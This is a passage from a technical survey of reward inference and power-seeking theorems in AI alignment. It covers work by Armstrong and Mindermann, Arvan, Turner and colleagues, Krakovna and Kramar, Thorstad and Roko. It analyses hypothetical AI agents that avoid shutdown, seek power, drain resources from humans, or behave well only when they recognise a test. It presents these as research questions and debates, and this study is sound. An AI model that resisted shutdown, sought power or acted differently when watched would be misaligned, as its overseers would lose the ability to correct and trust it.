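"Noisy" and "Boltzmann" refer to the same model of error, in which an agent is less likely to make a mistake the more value it would lose. The odds of choosing one action over another are e^(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in value and β measures how reliable the agent is. In the three-state example, a1 has a value 0.9 higher than a2 at s0, so an agent with β = 1 takes a1 about 71% of the time. An observer who knows β can calculate the gap from that percentage. An optimal agent would take a1 every time, even if the gap were a thousand times smaller, so its choices don't reveal the size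 of the gap.

An observer can therefore learn from mistakes, and for the same reason can learn more from noisy comparisons than from perfect ones. But the theorems assume that the observer knows β. Otherwise, the same 71% also fits a gap of 0.45 with β = 2, and the observer again can't determine the scale.

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result when it is used. If the aim is to find an optimal policy for the environment that supplied the data, neither shaping nor redistribution affects the result. Error-free rankings of trajectories are an exception, because they record which trajectory is better but not by how much. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 rank three outcomes in the same order as 0, 9 and 10, but the middle outcome is better than a coin toss between the other two only under the second set.

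Ambiguity does more harm when the environment changes. Suppose someone swaps the two actions at s0, so that a1 now leads to B and a2 to G. An agent that maximises Leave-G or Enter-G will switch to a2, while one that maximises Press-a1 will keep taking a1. The rewards related by shaping still favour the same action after the swap, but those related by redistribution no longer do. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data cannot rule out redistribution, the learned reward's average in the new environment could be any number for every state-action pair whose results have changed. The theorem depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. Data from several environments can shrink the ambiguity, much as moving the water in the maze separates a rat's goal from its habit.

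### When the agent may be irrational

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, but people are neither optimal nor Boltzmann-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π perfectly, which sets aside the difficulty of gathering data.

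Even then, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because some planner returns π whatever the reward. If rewards depend on the state and action and can only be 0 or 1, the three-state example has 2^6 = 64 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the eight policies to each, so there are 8^64 planners, or about 6 × 10^57. For any given reward function, exactly one-eighth of the planners return π. If all planners are equally likely, seeing π therefore doesn't change the probability of any reward function.

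An agent that doesn't know the reward function can do badly. The regret of a policy is the gap between its return and the best possible return. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that every policy has, under some reward function, at least half the largest regret possible. The proof uses only a reward function R and its negative. The best policy under R is the worst under −R, so a policy's two regrets add up to the full range of returns, and one of them must be at least half of it. With Grand-Clément's rewards, returns from s0 range from 0 to 4.74. Going to G has a regret of 0 under R and 4.74 under −R, while tossing a fair coin has a regret of 2.37 under both, and no policy has a smaller worst-case regret.

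No-free-lunch results of this kind usually lose their force once simpler hypotheses get more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here, because some very simple pairs are degenerate. They give three:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner returns π regardless.
- The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
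- The reward is the negative of the previous one, and the planner greedily takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. For any compatible pair, a short program can produce π by applying p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than π. A short program can also build each degenerate pair from π, so none of these is much more complex than π. If π takes a million bits and each of these short programs takes at most 100, every compatible pair needs at least 999,900 bits and each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100. These numbers are illustrative, and the argument works in any programming language that can express the steps briefly.

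A fourth construction, which need not be degenerate, takes the pair that correctly describes the person and reverses both parts, so that the new planner does with −R what the original did with R. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is identical, and the description is only a few bits longer. An AI system that inferred this pair and then maximised its reward would do the opposite of what the person wants. Engineers who write goals as quantities to be minimised routinely use such a reversed pair without harm, because they keep the planner and reward together. The danger comes from using the reward with a different planner.

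### Could the true pair still be the simplest?

The second step of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's wants and errors, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They give three reasons. First, a reasonable pair must describe biases in great detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what counts as a bias vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so picking one account requires information that isn't in the behaviour. Third, nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving a reasonable pair from behaviour, although people have studied rationality for thousands of years.

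Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, replied that these reasons show only that the reasonable pair is complex, and that it could still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. If the shortest program for π works by applying the person's real planner to their real reward, then each degenerate pair contains that program plus a little extra, so the reasonable pair is slightly simpler. He also thought that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but they could also write a degenerate pair, such as an empty initial state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens.

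Armstrong answered that the two cases differ, because a physicist who could predict everything would have finished the job, while someone who could predict a person's every action would still have to decide which actions were mistakes. He added that a couple of extra bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but others nearly as bad would replace them, and excluding them all would amount to specifying the right pair by hand. In his main argument, he compared the pairs to compressed files. The reasonable pair can reproduce both the behaviour and a detailed account of the person's biases, so it should take more space than a file that reproduces only the behaviour.

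Kokotajlo objected that this argument assumes its conclusion, since the account of biases might follow from the shortest program for the behaviour with almost no added complexity. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but said it needed support and that the long failure to find such a derivation was evidence against it. Kokotajlo himself didn't believe that the reasonable pair was the simplest. He suspected that the simplest program for a person's behaviour would have many parts and would not divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

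Neither the exchange nor the formal result settles the conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann treat pairs as comparable if their lengths differ by no more than some constant, but if each extra bit halves a pair's weight, a difference of 50 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 10^15. A pair can therefore be "among the simplest" and still have almost no probability, and nobody knows whether this would favour the reasonable pair or the degenerate ones. Kokotajlo's suspicion, if correct, is also a problem for simplicity, because a short program with many parts would still not show which parts are the person's values and which are errors that an assistant should correct.

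Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about what others want must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a small set of these assumptions, combined with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what people want.

### Arvan's infinitely many misaligned functions

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, draws a more sweeping conclusion about large language models, in a paper in the journal *AI & Society*. He doesn't count reward functions but the functions from inputs to outputs that a model might have learned. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, Arvan (2025) tells general readers that safety testing can at best give an illusion of having solved the problem. The argument has four premises:

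1. Language models are so complex that researchers must infer what a model has learned largely from observations of its outputs and its internal activity.
2. Any body of observations is finite.
3. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them equally well and depart from it only under conditions that have not yet occurred.
4. Functions that fit the evidence equally well are equally credible.

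Arvan concludes that misalignment is far more probable than alignment, however much evidence there is. The third premise comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations alone don't favour predicting that later emeralds will be green rather than blue.

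The count in the third premise is correct, but it leaves out the aligned functions. If a model faces an endless series of prompts and each has at least two acceptable answers, there are uncountably many aligned functions as well. The diagonal argument shows that they cannot be listed, whereas the functions that copy one aligned function up to the Nth prompt and then give a fixed bad answer can be. In terms of cardinality, neither aligned nor misaligned functions outnumber the others.

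Arvan's result follows if all functions are equally likely, but that assumption rules out all learning from experience, so it can't show that language models are especially hard to trust. If a model faces 1,000 new prompts, each with ten possible answers of which nine are acceptable, the chance that every answer is acceptable is 0.9^1,000, or about 2 × 10^−46. But the same assumption makes past answers irrelevant to future ones, so a model that had passed a billion tests would be no more trustworthy than one that had failed them all. It also implies that a pocket calculator will almost certainly start giving wrong answers, and that an honest colleague will soon begin to lie.

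More reasonable weights can give infinitely many misaligned functions a low total probability. Suppose a model has a 1/2 chance of behaving well forever, and a chance of 1/4 of first misbehaving on prompt 1, 1/8 on prompt 2, 1/16 on prompt 3 and so on. After ten good answers, infinitely many misaligned possibilities remain, but their total probability is less than 0.1%. If the chances for later prompts shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/(N(N + 1)) for prompt N, the total is about 8% after ten good answers and 1% after 99. Someone who gives permanent good behaviour no chance will never come to believe in it. All three sets of weights allow the same infinite number of misaligned functions, so the disagreement is about the fourth premise.

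The time-limited functions also apply less well to a language model than to emeralds. After training, the model's fixed weights and its input determine the probabilities of its outputs, so it cannot begin to misbehave on a certain date unless something in its input indicates the date. Its developers have the weights, which specify the function it computes, but they have no practical way to find out what that function does on every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^470 inputs that are 100 pieces long, far too many to check one by one.

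Much therefore depends on how well researchers can understand a network without running it on every input. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an explanation's faithfulness to a network is well defined. If so, evidence about internal causes could favour one function over another that gives the same outputs on every test. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) cites interpretable structure that researchers have found using sparse autoencoders, which break a large model's internal activity into separate features. The paper takes it as settled that some understanding is possible, but concedes that the degree needed for safety may well be out of reach.

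A narrower version of Arvan's worry still holds despite these objections. Suppose a model can tell tests from real use. It is equally likely to pass another test whether it always behaves well or behaves well only in tests, so no number of passed tests changes the odds between these two hypotheses. Evidence that could change them would have to come from inside the network, from tests the model can't recognise, or from knowledge of how training produces one kind of model or the other.

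## Permuting rewards: do most reward functions favour power?

Even when an agent's behaviour leaves its goal uncertain, the possible goals may call for some of the same actions. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some means are useful for a wide range of ends, so intelligent agents with different goals will probably pursue the same means. Writers on AI risk call this idea instrumental convergence, and their main example is power. Money helps with most projects, for instance, and being locked up or switched off hinders nearly all of them.

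Turner and colleagues formalised the idea in a paper first released in 2019 and published in 2021. No measure on the space of all reward functions is neutral, so they counted within small, finite families of them instead.

### Orbits

Permuting a reward function rearranges its rewards among the states. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permutations. If s0, G and B in the three-state example have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the orbit has 3! = 6 members. If the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, the orbit has three members. A function that gives every state the same reward is the only member of its orbit.

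Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, so the orbits divide an infinite space into finite sets. In the paper's sense, "most" reward functions favour X over Y if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour X as strictly favour Y. This definition needs no prior over the whole space, but it gives the members of each orbit equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others in practice.

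The definition also covers uncertainty about the reward function. The orbit of a probability distribution over reward functions is the set of distributions produced by permuting the states. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same source, permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged. Its orbit then has only one member, so an inequality that holds for "most" distributions must hold for this one.

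### Options and POWER

The paper's main example is a small building. From the start state, the agent can shut down for good or enter a room on the left or right. Each room has an entrance and two other states, upper and lower, and the agent can never go back to the start. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either the upper or lower state or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay only in the lower state, because the upper one always leads back down.

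The agent's options at a state are the visit distributions it can produce from there. With γ = 0.9, each distribution adds up to 10 discounted visits. After shutdown the agent has one option, 10 visits to the shutdown state. From the lower left state it has two, either 10 visits to that state or about 5.26 visits there and 4.74 to the upper one. From the lower right state it has the same two patterns in that room, plus a third in which it moves up at once and stays there, for 1 visit below and 9 above.

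Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by the best return the agent could get from a state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the return of an optimal policy starting in s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the remaining total into an average per step.

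Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent receives the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. From the lower right state, the agent can pick the better of two states and stay there. The higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the lower right state has a POWER of 2/3. The lower left state has a POWER of about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, because the agent can visit the upper state only every other step.

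POWER, like the probability that an action is optimal, depends on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution puts all its weight on a reward function that rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

### Copying one set of options into another

The theorems get around this by comparing sets of options. Swapping the labels of the two lower states, and those of the two upper states, turns both options of the lower left state into options of the lower right state. The right-hand set therefore contains a copy of the left-hand set, plus one more option.

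Now take any reward function R that makes the lower left state more valuable than the lower right one, and let R′ be R with the same labels swapped. The lower right state is worth at least as much under R′ as the lower left state is under R, because every left-hand option has a copy on the right. For the same reason, the lower left state is worth no more under R′ than the lower right state is under R. R′ therefore makes the lower right state more valuable. For example, if R gives a reward of 1 in both left-hand states and 0 elsewhere, the lower left state is worth 10 and the lower right state 0, and the swap exchanges those values.

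Different reward functions have different partners, so at least as many members of each orbit favour the right as favour the left. But a function that favours the right doesn't always have a partner that favours the left. For example, a function that gives a reward of 1 in each upper state and 0 elsewhere is its own partner, and under it the lower right state has a value of 9 and the lower left state has a value of 4.74.

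The same reasoning applies to actions. If two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the options after one contain a copy of the options after the other, most reward functions favour the action that leads to more options. This result holds for any discount factor, but few environments contain exact copies of this kind.

The paper's main theorem needs a looser match because it concerns agents that maximise average reward per step, the limit as γ approaches 1. Such an agent's average depends only on the pattern of states in which it finally settles. If one set of these patterns contains a copy of another set, and neither shares states with the remaining patterns, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. A shutdown state offers only one pattern, so average-reward maximisers tend to avoid it whenever they could settle elsewhere. In the game Pac-Man, dying leads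 to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though hardly any resemble the game's score.

The action with more POWER is sometimes not the one that most reward functions favour, so the theorem isn't simply true by definition. Turner and colleagues construct a case where one move keeps three end states within reach and has a POWER of 3/4, while another keeps only two and has a POWER of 2/3. But the second move is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour unless the third end state is the best.

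### Eighteen permutations out of twenty-four

Suppose an agent can settle in one of four end states, one of which is shutdown, and the states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are 4! = 24 permutations. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 3! = 6 of them and another state gets it in the other 18, so three quarters of the permutations favour avoiding shutdown. Including the start state, with a fifth reward, would give 90 permutations out of 120, which is the same share because the start state does not affect the long-run average reward.

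The 2021 theorem guarantees only half. Turner and colleagues suspected that more copies would give a stronger result, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved it. Take a permutation that favours shutdown, with 4 for shutdown and 3, 2 and 1 for X, Y and Z. Exchanging shutdown's reward with that of each other state gives three permutations that favour avoiding it:

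| | Shutdown | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Exchange with X | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Exchange with Y | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Exchange with Z | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

No two originals lead to the same result, because we can tell from the position of the 4 which exchange to undo. The 6 permutations that favour shutdown therefore have 18 different partners in total. In general, if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit makes the larger set at least as good. With 500 copies, that is more than 99.8%.

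The phrase "at least as good" covers ties. If three of the four end states have a reward of 1 and the fourth has 0, the orbit has four members. Shutdown ties for best in three of them, and only one strictly favours avoiding it. A designer who doesn't mind an agent being indifferent to shutdown could find those three acceptable.

### Decision rules that do not maximise

Turner and Tadepalli show that the argument also applies to agents that are not optimal, which includes most real agents, as long as their decision procedure is retargetable. This means that permuting the procedure's inputs can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one.

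They illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that has three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. These outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which makes six permutations. The table gives the probability of survival under four rules, and each column covers two of the permutations.

| Rule for choosing an outcome | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
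| Take the best | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the worst | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, with temperature 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under each of the first three rules, survival is more likely than death in four of the six permutations. Under the last rule, satisficing, survival is more likely in two of the six, and death is never more likely. The general result covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes.

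The procedure must be able to bring about the outcomes. An agent that picks a random end state will usually have to keep Pac-Man alive to get there, but one that presses random buttons will soon run into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli make the same point with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that is hard for learning algorithms because it rarely gives rewards. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so no choice of item rewards can make it go to the others. Now suppose an algorithm can explore three more rooms, and that the first room has only a key while the others also have a sword. Whenever the agent stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave.

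They conclude that more capable training methods will tend to be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce power-seeking. This is plausible for methods that people can direct to many tasks. But a procedure is not retargetable if it always does the same thing, or if it takes a particular action for reasons unrelated to the rewards.

### Which rewards may be permuted

The arguments so far allow every state to have its own reward. Nobody could write such a reward function for an environment with a trillion states. Designers instead reward features, such as points scored or ore collected, so we count the possible ways to weight those features.

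Restricting rewards in this way can strengthen the result. Suppose an agent can go left to two end states, both marked with a triangle, or right to three, marked with circles or a star. With five distinct rewards, 72 of the 120 permutations favour going right. That is three fifths, while the general theorem guarantees only half. If the reward depends only on the shape, there are three weights and six permutations. The triangle has the highest weight in two of the six, so the other four, or two thirds, favour going right.

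The tendency can disappear when the reward depends on other features. Suppose there are 999 end states in which the agent is running and one in which it is shut down. If every end state has a different reward, 99.9% of permutations favour avoiding shutdown. But if the reward depends only on whether the agent is running, there are two permutations, and one favours shutdown. The majority therefore depends on how finely the reward function distinguishes the agent's possible futures, as well as on how many there are.

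Rewards over states also exclude many goals that people can express as preferences over histories, which is where Bowling and colleagues start. Suppose an agent first decides whether to shut down and then chooses between two actions. If it is still running, each action leads to a different observation. If it has shut down, the model still records an action, but the action has no effect. This gives four histories of actions and observations, two with shutdown and two without. If each history has its own utility, half of the 24 permutations favour shutdown and half favour continuing, so the tendency to favour continuing disappears. If only observations matter, shutdown leads to one history and continuing to two, and two thirds of the permutations favour continuing.

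Ordinary goals usually concern results, which is a reason to leave actions out of the reward function. But some goals that matter for safety, such as "stop when told to", concern the agent's actions, and a reward that depends only on the resulting state may not capture such goals.

The 2021 theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent observes completely, and exact symmetry between sets of options. Turner and colleagues admit that irregular randomness can break this symmetry, but they expect the main conclusions to generalise. A small change to the four-state example supports this expectation. Suppose each attempt to reach X, Y or Z has a 1% chance of ending in shutdown instead. No relabelling turns certain shutdown into a 99% chance of X, so the theorem no longer applies. But an attempt to reach X still beats immediate shutdown exactly when X has the higher reward, and 18 of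 the 24 permutations still favour avoiding shutdown. How far this robustness extends is an open question. Turner and Tadepalli's central theorem does not require a finite environment, but they say they don't see how to apply it to infinite environments that an agent only partly observes.

### From reward functions to trained agents

An agent trained on a reward function that favours avoiding shutdown won't necessarily avoid it, because the agent may not have learned to pursue the training reward. Turner, who later criticised counting arguments about trained systems, noted in the 2022 paper that rewards adjust a network during training without ensuring that it tries to maximise them elsewhere.

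Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close this gap. They assume that training gives the agent a reward function as its goal, and that this function may differ from the one its designers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in training were optimal. Their example is the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both compatible with that training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

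The proof then puts the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or continue, and from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. Rewards in these new states don't affect what was optimal in training, so a compatible reward function stays compatible when they are permuted. Next, the proof swaps the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. In this model, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, so after the swap, going to the other state is better than shutting down if its expected number of discounted visits is above 1.

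That depends on how patient the agent is. If the agent reaches a state on its fifth step and can then stay there, the number of visits is γ^4/(1 − γ), which is about 6.6 for γ = 0.9 and 0.125 for γ = 0.5. If nine states pass the test, at least nine tenths of the compatible goals make the agent avoid shutdown.

To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They list this as a simplifying assumption, along with rewards that are never negative and the complete break between old and new states. The uniform choice is the least plausible of these assumptions. If every reward is equally likely in unvisited states, training has no influence on the agent's goals in those states, much as Arvan's assumption of equal credibility makes past answers irrelevant to future ones. Their own example suggests that learning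 works differently. The CoinRun agent had learned the wrong goal, but it pursued a recognisable extension of its training behaviour, which a random assignment of rewards to new positions would not predict. Counting policies or network weights instead of goals might also give a different answer.

The result still shows that good behaviour in training doesn't rule out avoiding shutdown later. Estimating how likely an AI is to avoid shutdown would require knowing how its goals extend from familiar situations to new ones.

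### What designers know

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most detailed criticism of these theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which raises five challenges to their use as evidence that AI will disempower humanity. The most relevant to counting reward functions is designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who choose the reward function, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people are likely to make.

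In the four-state example, suppose the designers want the agent to shut down on request, and have a 99% chance of giving shutdown the highest reward. The agent then has a 1% chance of avoiding shutdown, although three quarters of the permutations favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the case is not one of complete ignorance, but they argue that it may still be hard to find a member of the orbit that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs its own argument. The theorem doesn't provide one, since a designer's mistakes need not look like random permutations. For example, forgetting to penalise a robot for breaking vases leaves a feature out of the reward function, which is different from shuffling the rewards of every state.

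Weighting reward functions by description length doesn't restore the majority either. Permuting a reward function adds only the length of the permutation instruction to its description. If that instruction takes 20 bits, each reward function that favours shutdown has a partner that favours avoiding it, with at least 2^(−20), or about a millionth, of its weight. The probability of avoiding shutdown is therefore above zero, but this lower bound is far below one half.

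The version of the theorem for probability distributions covers any prior over reward functions, but it shows only that most permutations of that prior favour the larger set of options. Thorstad points out that an agent with fixed beliefs about reward acts on those beliefs and has no reason to care what it would do if they were permuted. Permutations matter only if the designers or the environment could easily have produced them, and judging that again requires information about the designers.

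Thorstad adds a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the alternatives are still X, Y and Z, the highest of the twelve distinct rewards falls in Dreamland in nine out of every twelve permutations. The same method that gave a 75% share to avoiding shutdown now gives 75% to entering Dreamland.

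Thorstad argues that this creates a dilemma for defenders of the theorem. They can say that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states similarly because they are much alike. But then counting states no longer shows what most agents would do, and this undermines the original count too. Or they can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have a simple remedy. This second option raises what Thorstad calls the challenge of threat durability, which is that a danger that is easy to fix is not much evidence of catastrophe.

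Defining reward over features instead of individual states partly solves the problem. If the reward depends on one feature that all of Dreamland shares and on three others that mark X, Y and Z, Dreamland's feature has the highest weight in only a quarter of the permutations. However, this answer takes the first side of the dilemma, because it replaces a count of states with a claim about which differences an agent will care about, and that claim needs evidence about real training.

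### From keeping options to taking over

Thorstad also distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. His example is robbing a bank. The money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't do it even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same distinction, on the grounds that agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one.

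The theorems mostly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and Thorstad says that moving from these results to human disempowerment is premise shifting. POWER measures only the agent's own prospects, and the environments contain no humans, so an increase in the agent's POWER is not a loss to anyone else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when this disempowers other agents. The narrower result still matters, because an agent that resists being switched off is a serious problem for its operators even if it has no wider ambitions.

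Thorstad also objects that the theorems treat the agent as a wise fool, clever enough to overpower humanity yet modelled as a simple reinforcement learner that maximises rewards attached to states. Turner and Tadepalli partly answer this by extending the theorem to many other decision rules. They also suggest that different rewards would instil different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. They label this speculation, and Thorstad replies that it goes well beyond what they proved.

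Thorstad's last challenge concerns morality. Suppose an agent can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If the true moral values of these acts are all different, 18 of their 24 permutations rank one of the three harmful acts first. Nobody would infer that a moderately decent person has a 75% chance of harming her. Thorstad cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so we can't assume that AI systems will lack moral understanding. This evidence is weaker on motivation, which he treats as a separate question. A system may know which act people would condemn and still choose it, but we can't learn how often this will happen by counting permutations.

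In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved an earlier theorem with a similar conclusion, without using permutations. Their model divides the universe into regions, with resources that an agent can move between them. If the agent's utility from one region can vary by at most c, and draining that region would let the agent gain more than c elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. Thorstad objects that designers could give a large weight to the region where humans live, which would make the agent bring resources into it. As with the orbits, the dangerous result depends on an assumption about which values the agent ends up with.

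### Random desires and rankings of power

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test instrumental convergence. Gallow finds that even when an agent's desires are random, rationality biases it towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its present desires and, in Thorstad's summary, towards keeping options open.

The bias against chance can arise from averaging. Suppose an agent can have A for certain, B for certain or a coin toss between C and D, and its utilities for all four are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The value of the coin toss is the average of two draws, so it is extreme less often than a single draw. The coin toss is the best choice with probability 7/24, or about 29%, compared with about 35% each for A and B, so the bias is real but doesn't make the agent's choice easy to predict.

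These results give limited support to fears of a takeover. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might even close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. A tendency to preserve options also differs from a drive to have as many as possible. The bias towards preserving desires is also disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue anything it wants.

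Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favourable to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. He concludes that the claim contains at least an element of truth but may have little predictive value, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, a factory and a newspaper both give their owner power, but each lets the owner do some things that the other doesn't.

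Tarsney finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The mathematics of option sets suggests one reason. If an agent can do everything from one position that it can do from another, the first position's options include the second's actual options, not just a relabelled copy of them. The best return from the first position is then at least as high under every reward function, so there is no need to count permutations or treat them as equally likely. This comparison leaves out what the agent gives up to reach the position, the risk of failing on the way and any objection it has to the means. An agent whose goals make it care about those things may still decline to seize power.

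## Proving that a good policy exists without finding it

Counting can also support a hopeful conclusion. *A Nonconstructive Existence Proof of Aligned Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay by a writer who uses the name Roko, argues that an aligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans that still does what they want, is possible in principle. Roko was responding to people who think it is not. The proof is non-constructive, like the count of expressible rankings, so it does not show how to find or build such a system. Here the goal is a ranking of outcomes, and the objects counted are policies written out as tables.

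### From finite inputs to a best table

The core of the argument has four steps:

1. A digital system receives a finite number of bits and sends a finite number of bits to its actuators, the parts that act on the world.
2. A lookup table gives an output for every possible input. With n input bits and m output bits there are (2^m)^(2^n) tables, which is a finite number.
3. Each table leads to some outcome. If people's preferences put all outcomes in a consistent order, at least one table is as good as any other.
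4. A finite circuit of logic gates can implement any table, so some circuit brings about the best outcome.

With three input bits and one output bit, for example, a table has 8 rows and there are 2^8 = 256 possible tables. We can turn a table into a circuit using selectors, small circuits that pass on one of two signals depending on an input bit. Four selectors use the third bit to select a row from each pair, two use the second bit to select between those results, and one uses the first bit to select the output. Each selector takes three gates, so the seven selectors take 21 gates.

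Finiteness matters in the third step. If an endless list of options had values of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, every option would have a better one after it and none would be best.

Roko considers only states of the world that a group of people could in principle bring about with their hands, voices and other actuators. Roko describes each state with a list of instructions for reaching it, and limits the list's length in bits to the number of neurons in all human brains, about 7 × 10^20. The number of states is therefore finite, though it may have some 2 × 10^20 digits. A machine that made the same movements would reach the same states, so Roko concludes that a machine could achieve whatever people could.

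The argument depends on a consistent ranking of outcomes, and one commenter doubted that human preferences provide one. Roko replied that alignment means turning a given ranking into actions, so the lack of a ranking is a different problem. The commenter answered that "aligned" has no clear meaning without a ranking. Roko's reply preserves the proof but makes it conditional on a ranking that nobody has written down.

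### Is the best table a superintelligence?

The most serious objection in the discussion concerned the word "superintelligence". Every superintelligence is presumably a computational process, but proving that some computational process leads to the best outcome does not prove that a superintelligence does. Roko replied that any process that achieves the best possible outcome for you is a superintelligence, and asked what else the word could mean. The objector answered that people who call aligned superintelligence impossible mean something more intelligent than any human. They may believe that the best possible futures contain no such thing.

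The objector is right about the logic. If the best thing a machine could do were nothing, the best table would have a blank output in every row, and an unplugged computer would meet Roko's definition. One could repair the proof by considering only tables that outperform people on a stated list of tasks. That set is also finite, so if it has any members, it has a best one. But the best table in that set could still be bad, and the sceptics dispute whether it would be good.

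A table also lacks the ability to learn, which many people include in intelligence. Bennett (2023) points out that even a lookup table can make accurate predictions once it has seen every example, and holds that how efficiently a system learns is what matters. A report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, argues that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence, though the two can be separated. A large enough table could qualify under a definition based on competence, but not under one based on learning, however good its answers.

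### More functions than states

Another commenter objected that some functions have no physical implementation. If the world has N possible states, there are 2^N ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each state, so three states give eight functions. 2^N is always larger than N, and any machine that computes one of these functions is part of some state of the world, so there are too few states to implement every function. Roko replied that the proof concerns only whether the function exists, not whether any state implements it. The commenter answered that if no suitable function could be implemented, aligned superintelligence would be impossible in the sense that people care about.

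The objection proves that some functions are missing, but not that the good ones are. It also assumes that the machine's input is the complete state of the world. A memory of M bits has 2^M states, so it can hold any table with n input bits and one output bit if M is at least 2^n. A table with ten input bits needs 1,024 bits of memory, which any computer has.

### Outcomes and processes

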